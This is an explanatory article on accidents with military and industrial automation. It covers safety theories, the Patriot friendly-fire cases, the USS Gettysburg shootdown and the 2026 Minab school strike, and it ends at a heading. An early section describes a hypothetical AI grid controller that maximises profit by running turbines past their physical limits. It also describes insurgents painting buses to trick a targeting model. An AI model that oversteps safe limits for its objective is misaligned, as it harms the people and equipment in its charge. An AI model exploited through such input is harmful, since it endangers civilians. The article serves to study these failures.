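# Accidents with military and industrial AI: how they could happen and how they could be prevented

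## What counts as an accident, and how safety research explains accidents

An accident with military or industrial AI happens when software that directs weapons or runs vehicles, markets or plants does harm that nobody in charge of it intended. Examples include an air defence system that destroys a friendly aircraft, a trading program that loses its owner a fortune within an hour, and a driverless car that injures a pedestrian. Some of the best documented cases involve older automation, in which programmers wrote out every rule. Others involve machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. Most of the concepts for thinking about the newer cases come from engineers and sociologists who studied accidents in reactors, aircraft and chemical plants long before AI was widely used.

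### Accidents, hazards and near misses

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defined an accident in 1995 as an "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" event that causes some specified level of loss, in a passage that the safety researcher Peter Ladkin quotes. By this definition, an explosion is still an accident even if the company knew that the vessel could burst.

Weapons need a narrower definition of an accident because they are meant to cause harm. In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) proposed defining an accident as harm to people whom nobody meant to harm, or harm at a time or place that nobody intended. Under this definition, a deliberate act can still cause an accident. If a crew fires on an airliner because they believe it is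 a fighter jet, the passengers' deaths are an accident even though the crew meant to fire. Friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is also an accident.

The definition excludes deliberate misuse and enemy attacks, but the line can be hard to draw. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a hypothetical case in which insurgents paint patterns on school buses so that an American targeting program marks the buses as enemy vehicles, and analysts then order a strike. Because the insurgents intended this, it is an attack that exploits a weakness in the program, even though the analysts did not mean to hit school buses. The same weakness could cause an accident without any insurgents involved.

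A hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident if conditions outside the system are unfavourable. A runaway reaction in a chemical plant is a hazard even if it dies down by itself. A near miss is a sequence of events that could have ended in an accident but did not. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a near miss involving eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

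Weaponised AI includes both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system only proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve. UNIDIR warned that a definition limited to autonomous weapons could miss important failures if advisory software came to shape the choice of targets before launch. Industrial systems include fleets of cars that run the same program, flight controls, trading programs, power grids, chemical plants, and software agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. They are industrial in scale because one program governs many machines or one large process, so a single error can have widespread effects.

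### Four explanations of accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most quoted theory of accidents after the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Perrow calls a system complex when its parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. A system is tightly coupled when one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that there is no time to intervene. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* explains that such a process, once started, has to finish within a certain period. People can solve the problems that complexity creates if they have time, but tight coupling removes that time. UNIDIR recounts that the operators at Three Mile Island disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

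Perrow called such accidents "normal", meaning that they are inherent in the system's design and will eventually happen, even if rarely. Extra safety devices do not eliminate them, because each device adds connections of its own. Reorganisation does not help much either, because a complex system needs people on the spot who can decide for themselves, while a tightly coupled one needs central control, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could have both.

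If that is right, industries that combine complexity and tight coupling should have the worst records. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compared Perrow's chart with the history of accidents and found a poor match. Nuclear weapons and aircraft sit in the chart's most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and commercial flying was very safe. Mining and much of manufacturing, which Perrow rated low, have killed many people. Perrow had conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues thought the deeper mistake was to grade whole industries, because engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. For example, air traffic control keeps aircraft well apart and divides the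 sky into sectors so that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. Their criticism weakens the claim that accidents are inevitable far more than it weakens the concepts of complexity and coupling, which still explain well why a fast automated system is hard to rescue.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, asked instead why some organisations that do very dangerous work hardly ever have a disaster. They studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, and related research covered air traffic control, electricity grids and fire crews. The researchers credited the habits of expecting failure and looking for it, distrusting simple explanations, and, in an emergency, giving authority to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing. On this theory, accidents should stay rare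 wherever an organisation cultivates these habits, however hazardous its technology.

The weak point is the choice of cases, because the researchers picked organisations with good records and so could not tell whether the habits had produced those records. Leveson and colleagues added that the conditions were unusually favourable: a carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather, calling off a landing is almost always safe, and the crews know their technology thoroughly because it changes so slowly. Rochlin and colleagues, however, described carriers as the "least stable environment" they had studied. Both descriptions can be true, because the machinery changes over decades even though conditions at sea change by the hour. For AI, the pace of technical change matters most, and an organisation that replaces its models every few months has little chance to learn its equipment as well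 as a carrier crew does.

Case histories did not settle the dispute between the two schools. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses with nuclear weapons, but Leveson and colleagues remarked that readers can take them as evidence of luck or as evidence that the defences worked.

Leveson's own theory rejects the assumption, which she finds in both schools, that accidents begin when something breaks. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999 even though its legs, engines and software all met their specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal for the hardware. The software engineers had instructions that such a signal meant touchdown, so their program shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

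Leveson (2026) therefore argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that safety is a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the process it controls, and feedback from sensors keeps that model up to date. Accidents can happen when parts break, but also when the model no longer matches the process, or when nobody has set and enforced the limits that the process must not cross.

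The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, illustrates her point, because every protective device worked as its designers intended until the reactor burst. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. Gas formed and the pressure rose. Liquid in a neighbouring vessel then passed its maximum level, and a protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. Engineers had configured the control software for normal running, so it gave the operators little or no help during a restart and did not show them how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added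 heat.

If Leveson is right, better components and more spares will not prevent accidents like this one, but looking for missing limits and missing feedback might. She has built a method of hazard analysis on that idea. The evidence is still thin, and Leveson acknowledges that researchers have made very few scientific comparisons with older methods. Pettersson, Axelsson and colleagues note in *Strengths and Limitations of Existing STAMP Tools for Analyzing System of Systems* that analysts do much of the work by hand, which makes complex systems difficult to analyse. Investigators can also describe almost any accident as inadequate control after it happens, so the theory is better at guiding an investigation than at predicting which system will fail next.

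Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the two sociological schools begin too late, when a military organisation already has its software. He places the decisive moment years earlier, when officials write the requirements and contractors design to them. American defence software has usually followed a "waterfall" sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and deployment. Operators comment only near the end, when changes are expensive. In 1991 a Patriot air defence system in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because a timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to leave the machine on for so long. Ding traces both this failure and the Patriot's later attacks on friendly aircraft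 to the waterfall process.

The collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors, fits the argument well. The ship's navigation system let several stations take over the steering when it ran in backup mode, and its touch screens had replaced mechanical throttles. The navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists about the modernisation. Crews it surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

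Ding's theory predicts that accidents will come from flaws that users could have pointed out early, and that forces that involve their operators from the start will have fewer accidents. His positive evidence for the second prediction is a single case from the 17-day Kabul airlift of 2021, when engineers repaired the air force's planning software within twelve hours with help from its users. All of Ding's cases are American, and he grants that each accident had several overlapping causes. The *McCain*'s bridge crew, for example, were also exhausted and poorly trained. The theory is best taken as an addition to the others, because a flawed purchase can leave a navy with a complex, tightly coupled system that its crews cannot manage.

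Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one mechanism that recurs in accident reports whichever theory one prefers. UNIDIR cites it as a cause of accidents in fields from aviation to medicine, and time pressure can make it worse. Requiring a person to approve every target is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that defeats several safeguards, or several copies of a system, at once. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Its booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but the failure of the first caused the second to fail too. Trust in the second seal had also made managers more willing to launch in cold weather.

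The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew another concept, normalisation of deviance, from the same disaster. It is the gradual acceptance of a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it so far. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies now treat uneventful releases in the same way. They acknowledge that their historical cases cannot show how often normalising deviance leads to disaster, because all of them were disasters.

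### What learned models add

Much of this applies to AI unchanged. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is so different from other technology that safety research must start again. They point out that a good AUC, a common test score for models, describes only one component, while safety depends on how the model works with its sensors, its users and the organisation around them. Even so, learned models differ from ordinary software in ways that make accidents harder to foresee.

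An engineer could find the Patriot's timing error in the code and correct it, but nobody wrote down the behaviour of a learned model. The model consists of many numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs fit the examples. No line in it defines what counts as a tank, so reviewers have much less to read when they check the design against its requirements. They can still examine the goal that the designers set, but that goal can also be wrong. Arnold and Toner imagine an electricity company whose software maximises profit during a heat wave and drives the turbines past their physical limits because its objective left out wear and tear.

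Their performance is also hard to predict outside the operating envelope, the conditions for which a system was designed and tested. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which usually accurate image classifiers identified patterns resembling static as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Image models have improved greatly since then, but the envelope is still hard to define. An engineer can state a pump's limits in degrees and bars, but nobody can list in advance every difference from the training data that will affect a model's performance, and the model may report high confidence even when it is wrong.

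Identical copies of a system share the same flaws. In another of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, a company updates its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face close to the windscreen. Buses in several cities then carry a singer's portrait, and the taxis stop short beside them, causing thousands of collisions. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one in the same week. Scharre concludes that a military has to consider how much damage a type of weapon could do if every unit failed together. A second copy of the same model is not an independent check on the first, because whatever makes one fail can also make the other fail, as with *Challenger*'s spare seal.

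Any accident with a military or industrial system raises the questions of what failed and how much time there was to intervene. The failure may lie in a part, in the interaction of parts that each worked, or in the requirement they all fulfilled. On intervention, Scharre distinguishes systems that wait for a person's approval at each step, systems that a person watches and can interrupt, and systems whose results people learn only afterwards. Nominal supervision may be of little use when there is too little time to react, as when an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car has to take the wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic.

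To explain an accident, it helps to ask which safeguard was missing, whether it would have worked in the time available, and who knew of the risk beforehand. Kroll and colleagues argue that the risks behind famous disasters were generally well known and that organisations failed to act on them. This is hard to reconcile with Perrow's view of accidents as surprises that nobody could have foreseen. Hindsight favours the first view, because investigators look for the warnings that came true and rarely count the ones that did not. But some warnings were specific. Before the explosion at Moerdijk, the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants.

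## Air defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft

An air defence system can fail to stop an enemy missile or fire at a friendly aircraft, and precautions against either mistake tend to make the other more likely. In 1991, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aircrew. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. None of these air defence systems was a modern machine-learning model.

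### From radar echo to launch

A radar sends out pulses and detects the echoes from objects they hit. Each echo gives one position. From a series of positions, called a track, the computer calculates the object's height, speed and direction. The software classifies the track by comparing these figures with what its programmers expected of an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. Patriot's operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

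Classification identifies what an object is, but the crew relies on identification friend or foe (IFF) to determine whose it is. A ground station or ship sends a coded question by radio, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder or the equipment that sends the question may be faulty.

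Patriot can then engage in either of two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has more than 35 years' experience with air defence systems. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

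Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Full automation made sense for Safeguard because people would have accepted almost any risk to prevent a nuclear strike. Patriot operates in the lower sky, where the traffic is denser and much harder to interpret. The army introduced it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. That changed because of ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement.

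### Dhahran, 1991: an error in the clock

The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the Dhahran failure to the way the computer converted time. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), once Patriot's radar has detected something that moves like a Scud, the Iraqi ballistic missile, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then processes only the echoes from an area around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirms that the object is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile's echoes.

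The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count before it could calculate a position. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer dated from the 1970s and could hold only 24 binary digits of a number at a time, so it cut off the rest. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, likewise describes the fault as a slight truncation. The loss came to about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second, or roughly one part in a million. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3.6 million times 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. Because a Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, even that small error moved the gate a long way. GAO calculated the following values:

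| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot can no longer track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and it did not fire.

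Patriot was used in conditions very different from those it was designed for. Its engineers had built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and they expected each battery to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stood in permanent positions and ran for days.

The army knew of the fault two weeks before the attack. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office on 11 February 1991. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but they never worked out how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking altogether. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. The Scud struck on 25 February, and the new software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime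 transport.

The crew could have worked around the fault without the new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the gate close to its target, although nobody can know whether the interceptor would then have hit. American commanders also had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared that a recorder could shut the system down. The army might have found the fault sooner if they had. Israeli commanders used recorders, which is why the warning came from Israel.

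### The Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003

Hawley thinks the army drew the wrong lesson from the 1991 war. It was proud of Patriot's performance against Scuds and began to rely on the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Over the following years, it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the army acknowledged that control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

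During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when the Patriot battery guarding the base classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery received no IFF reply that would have corrected the mistake. Its crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

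*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports that the American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. The American board concluded that the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. The Royal Air Force also criticised Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, its rules of engagement and the crew's unrealistic training. Nobody expected such missiles in that area, and a deliberate pause might have given the system time to classify the aircraft correctly. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have shown its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The British defence ministry described the Americans as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions" (The Register, 2004).

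Pausing is harder for a crew when a missile seems to be heading for its own radar than it looks to someone recommending it afterwards. The general in charge of the army's air defence centre described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an extra check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. According to Hawley, this precaution helped cause the next accident. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the director either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries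 were still in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead found an F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed him. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both accidents had done what the army had trained them to do.

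### Supervising a system that is usually right

After the two accidents, the general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant at the right moment. Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods in which nothing unusual happens. Operators who only monitor a system understand the situation less well than those who control it directly, so they notice trouble later and take longer to intervene. A long run of successes also makes checking seem unnecessary. Experiments on automation bias are consistent with his answer.

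Hawley found that automation increases the need for skilled operators, contrary to what many developers expect, because operators can correct a system only if they understand how its software reaches its results. Patriot crews had learned drills by rote, and the army judged them ready once they could carry out the procedures. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Even a better crew would have had few opportunities to intervene, because the Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing. Official policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having somebody at the console.

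Hawley had argued against the automatic mode since before Patriot entered service, so he had reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right. But he made his prediction in 1992, in a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and he recalls one of the army's investigators telling him that it had covered everything that happened in 2003. He also reports that similar incidents occurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and the operators faced situations they had not trained for.

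The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, took a more favourable view of Patriot as a whole. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, clearly intercepting eight and probably the ninth. But the board said that Mode 4, the version of IFF then in use, had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed the weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot also exchanged too little information with other air defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

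The board's other main criticism was that Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust the software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, a system that mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will produce about as many false targets as real ones. Patriot did better, shooting down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. But those two made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The same arithmetic applies to a learned classifier. Better training can make its errors rarer, but as long as nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a low error rate can still mean that many of its targets are friendly.

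The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing Mode 4 and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. The air force had already taken a more drastic step after the second accident by requiring Patriot units to get its specific approval for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask, and thought it effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to control each engagement, and he does not want to abolish the automatic mode.

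### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

The ships and aircraft in the Red Sea in December 2024 had much better equipment than the forces in Iraq. They used Mode 5, a newer version of IFF, and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The cruiser *Gettysburg* also carried Aegis, an automated command and weapons control system that helps a crew deal with heavy air and sea traffic. *Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its strike group, which were fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen.

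The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the group had hardly worked together. A shortage of supply tankers had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). *Gettysburg* spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the rest of the group, and took no part in planning the air strikes of 21 December. Shukla, drawing on the redacted report, notes that the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters.

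The crew also had little reason to rely on their equipment. IFF had failed an average of eleven times a day in the preceding week, and five more times in the last five hours. Nobody reported the last five failures to the strike group, even though its commander had ordered all ships to keep IFF fully working.

The accident happened just before midnight Universal Time on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. *Gettysburg* lost Link 16 at 18:15, about when the strike aircraft took off, and Air Force Times reports that the outage lasted until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The strike aircraft were back aboard the carrier by 21:51. Some defending fighters, refuelling jets and a radar plane were still in the air, but people aboard *Gettysburg* believed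 all friendly aircraft had landed.

By then, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane's own radar had developed a fault. While the last jets were returning, a new watch took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat. The Washington Times (2025) reported that IFF was malfunctioning again and that the new team did not know. Two returning F/A-18s therefore appeared on the screens as unknown contacts.

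*Gettysburg* detected the two tracks at 23:23, and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. About a minute later, the ship announced by radio that it was engaging and fired at the leading jet. The jet was descending through 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The jet's crew first thought the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and both survived. About 40 seconds after the first launch, *Gettysburg* fired at the second jet, which was five nautical miles behind the first. The pilot accelerated and turned, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths away. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

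During the engagement, at 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had previously shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. Calls for a ceasefire went ignored or unheard, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The launches were only 40 seconds apart, so someone would have had to give the order almost immediately to prevent the attack on the second crew.

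The group worked by "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own authority unless a superior overrules them. This saves time in a missile attack, but it is a safeguard only if the superiors can see what is happening and speak up quickly. The investigators thought the superiors could have done so here. People across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

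The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion as causes. It does not mention equipment, which seems to understate the equipment's role. Navy officials told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting faults in Aegis. The greatest danger was that the watch did not know the IFF had failed. Unless a team knows its IFF is broken, it may take the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy instead of disregarding it and checking by radio.

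USS *Vincennes*, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Unlike *Gettysburg*'s crew, who had too little information, they misread or ignored correct information. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) compares the case with a disaster off Sicily in 1943, when American gunners who had been under air attack for two days fired on their own transport planes. The gunners had no computers, but under stress they "saw what they expected to see". *Gettysburg*'s crew had also just spent hours defending against missiles. Better displays can make such mistakes less likely, but they cannot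 stop crews under stress from expecting an attack.

### Unavoidable, badly managed or badly designed?

Perrow's theory best fits the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. A false track, a standby order, an ambiguous command and a seeker that found the wrong object combined in a way that nobody is likely to have foreseen. An extra safeguard also created a new way for the accident to happen, as Perrow would expect. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", but he had also predicted that accidents of this kind would happen if the army kept using the automatic mode, and he named remedies. A simple design change, such as a warning that making a launcher ready in automatic mode would fire it, might have saved White's life.

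The *Gettysburg* shootdown gives the strongest support to the view that organisations cause or prevent accidents. One team controlled the fighters from the carrier, another controlled missile defence from the cruiser, and the two had seldom practised together. Nobody passed on the news that equipment was failing, and nobody with authority intervened in time. Rochlin and colleagues had found the opposite habits on aircraft carriers. On the same deployment, *Truman* collided with a merchant ship and lost two more F/A-18s, one after a part failed in the gear that stops landing aircraft. Investigators traced that failure to a missing washer, which the crew had overlooked during maintenance. The deployment supports Leveson and colleagues' objection that carriers' good record came partly from favourable peacetime conditions.

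Patriot's history supports much of Ding's case against the way the military buys its software. Its automatic mode came from a system with a different purpose, and its makers fielded a control interface that Hawley had found badly error-prone. In an interview that *Machine Failing* quotes, Hawley recalled that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but that the money had already been spent. Ding goes too far, however, when he argues that a better organisation could not have prevented the deaths at Dhahran. The rounding error was a design flaw, but a better organisation could have decided to use the recorders and to include a number in the warning.

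The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, yet it was *Gettysburg* that shot down a friendly jet. The comparison is rough, because the ships did not all face the same attacks or have the same duties. Still, it suggests that the faulty software led to a shootdown only in combination with a new watch team, a strike group that had barely trained together and a crew who thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

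## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States was attacking the naval base next door, which belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The missiles hit the school because American intelligence records still described its building as part of the base, a mistake that had been in the records for years.

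The software was also much newer than Patriot or Aegis. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that uses learned models to recognise objects in images and a large language model to work with text. How much these models contributed is disputed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, so the public account is based on satellite images and what officials told journalists anonymously.

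### How the school stayed on the target list

Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, used satellite images to show that the school and the base formed a single compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that there were three public entrances and a sports field on the asphalt, and that the walls were now blue and pink. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. The school also had a "years-long online presence", according to the legal analysts at Just Security.

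In 2019, an American analyst recorded that the naval facility seemed to have become a school, according to press reports cited in a letter from senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). But the analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database from which the military develops its targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, identifies that database as MIDB, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years late, and in 2020 government auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

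Analysts reviewed the site several more times after 2019, according to the senators' letter, but the entry stayed the same. Nobody has publicly explained why. Low priority may be part of the reason. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

As the war approached, the DIA sent data on the site to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, with a code that marked the school as a military target. Officers there used the data to set the coordinates for the strike. If the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times that this check sometimes does not happen in the opening days of a war.

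Three sources told CNN that senior officials received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams recounts. The alerts were built into the software the military uses to develop targets, and analysts could not update everything before the attack began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. Cohen adds in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that these sources thought the decision had contributed directly to the attack on the school.

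Reviewers should have had one more chance to notice the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that when the United States selects a target long in advance, called a "deliberate" target, people review it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare images pixel by pixel and find changes. But a reviewer who sees only a current picture of a walled building beside a naval base, with a record that lists it as military, has little reason to ask. Former officials could not say whether anyone requested the comparison.

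The missiles hit during morning lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45 local time. Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while other Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died. The Airwars count is the easiest to check because the group publishes its list of victims.

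The UN mission saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the early findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions. The strike is still an accident by UNIDIR's definition if nobody meant to hit a school, but an accident can be a crime when the people responsible neglected precautions they owed the victims.

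### What Maven does and where a person approves

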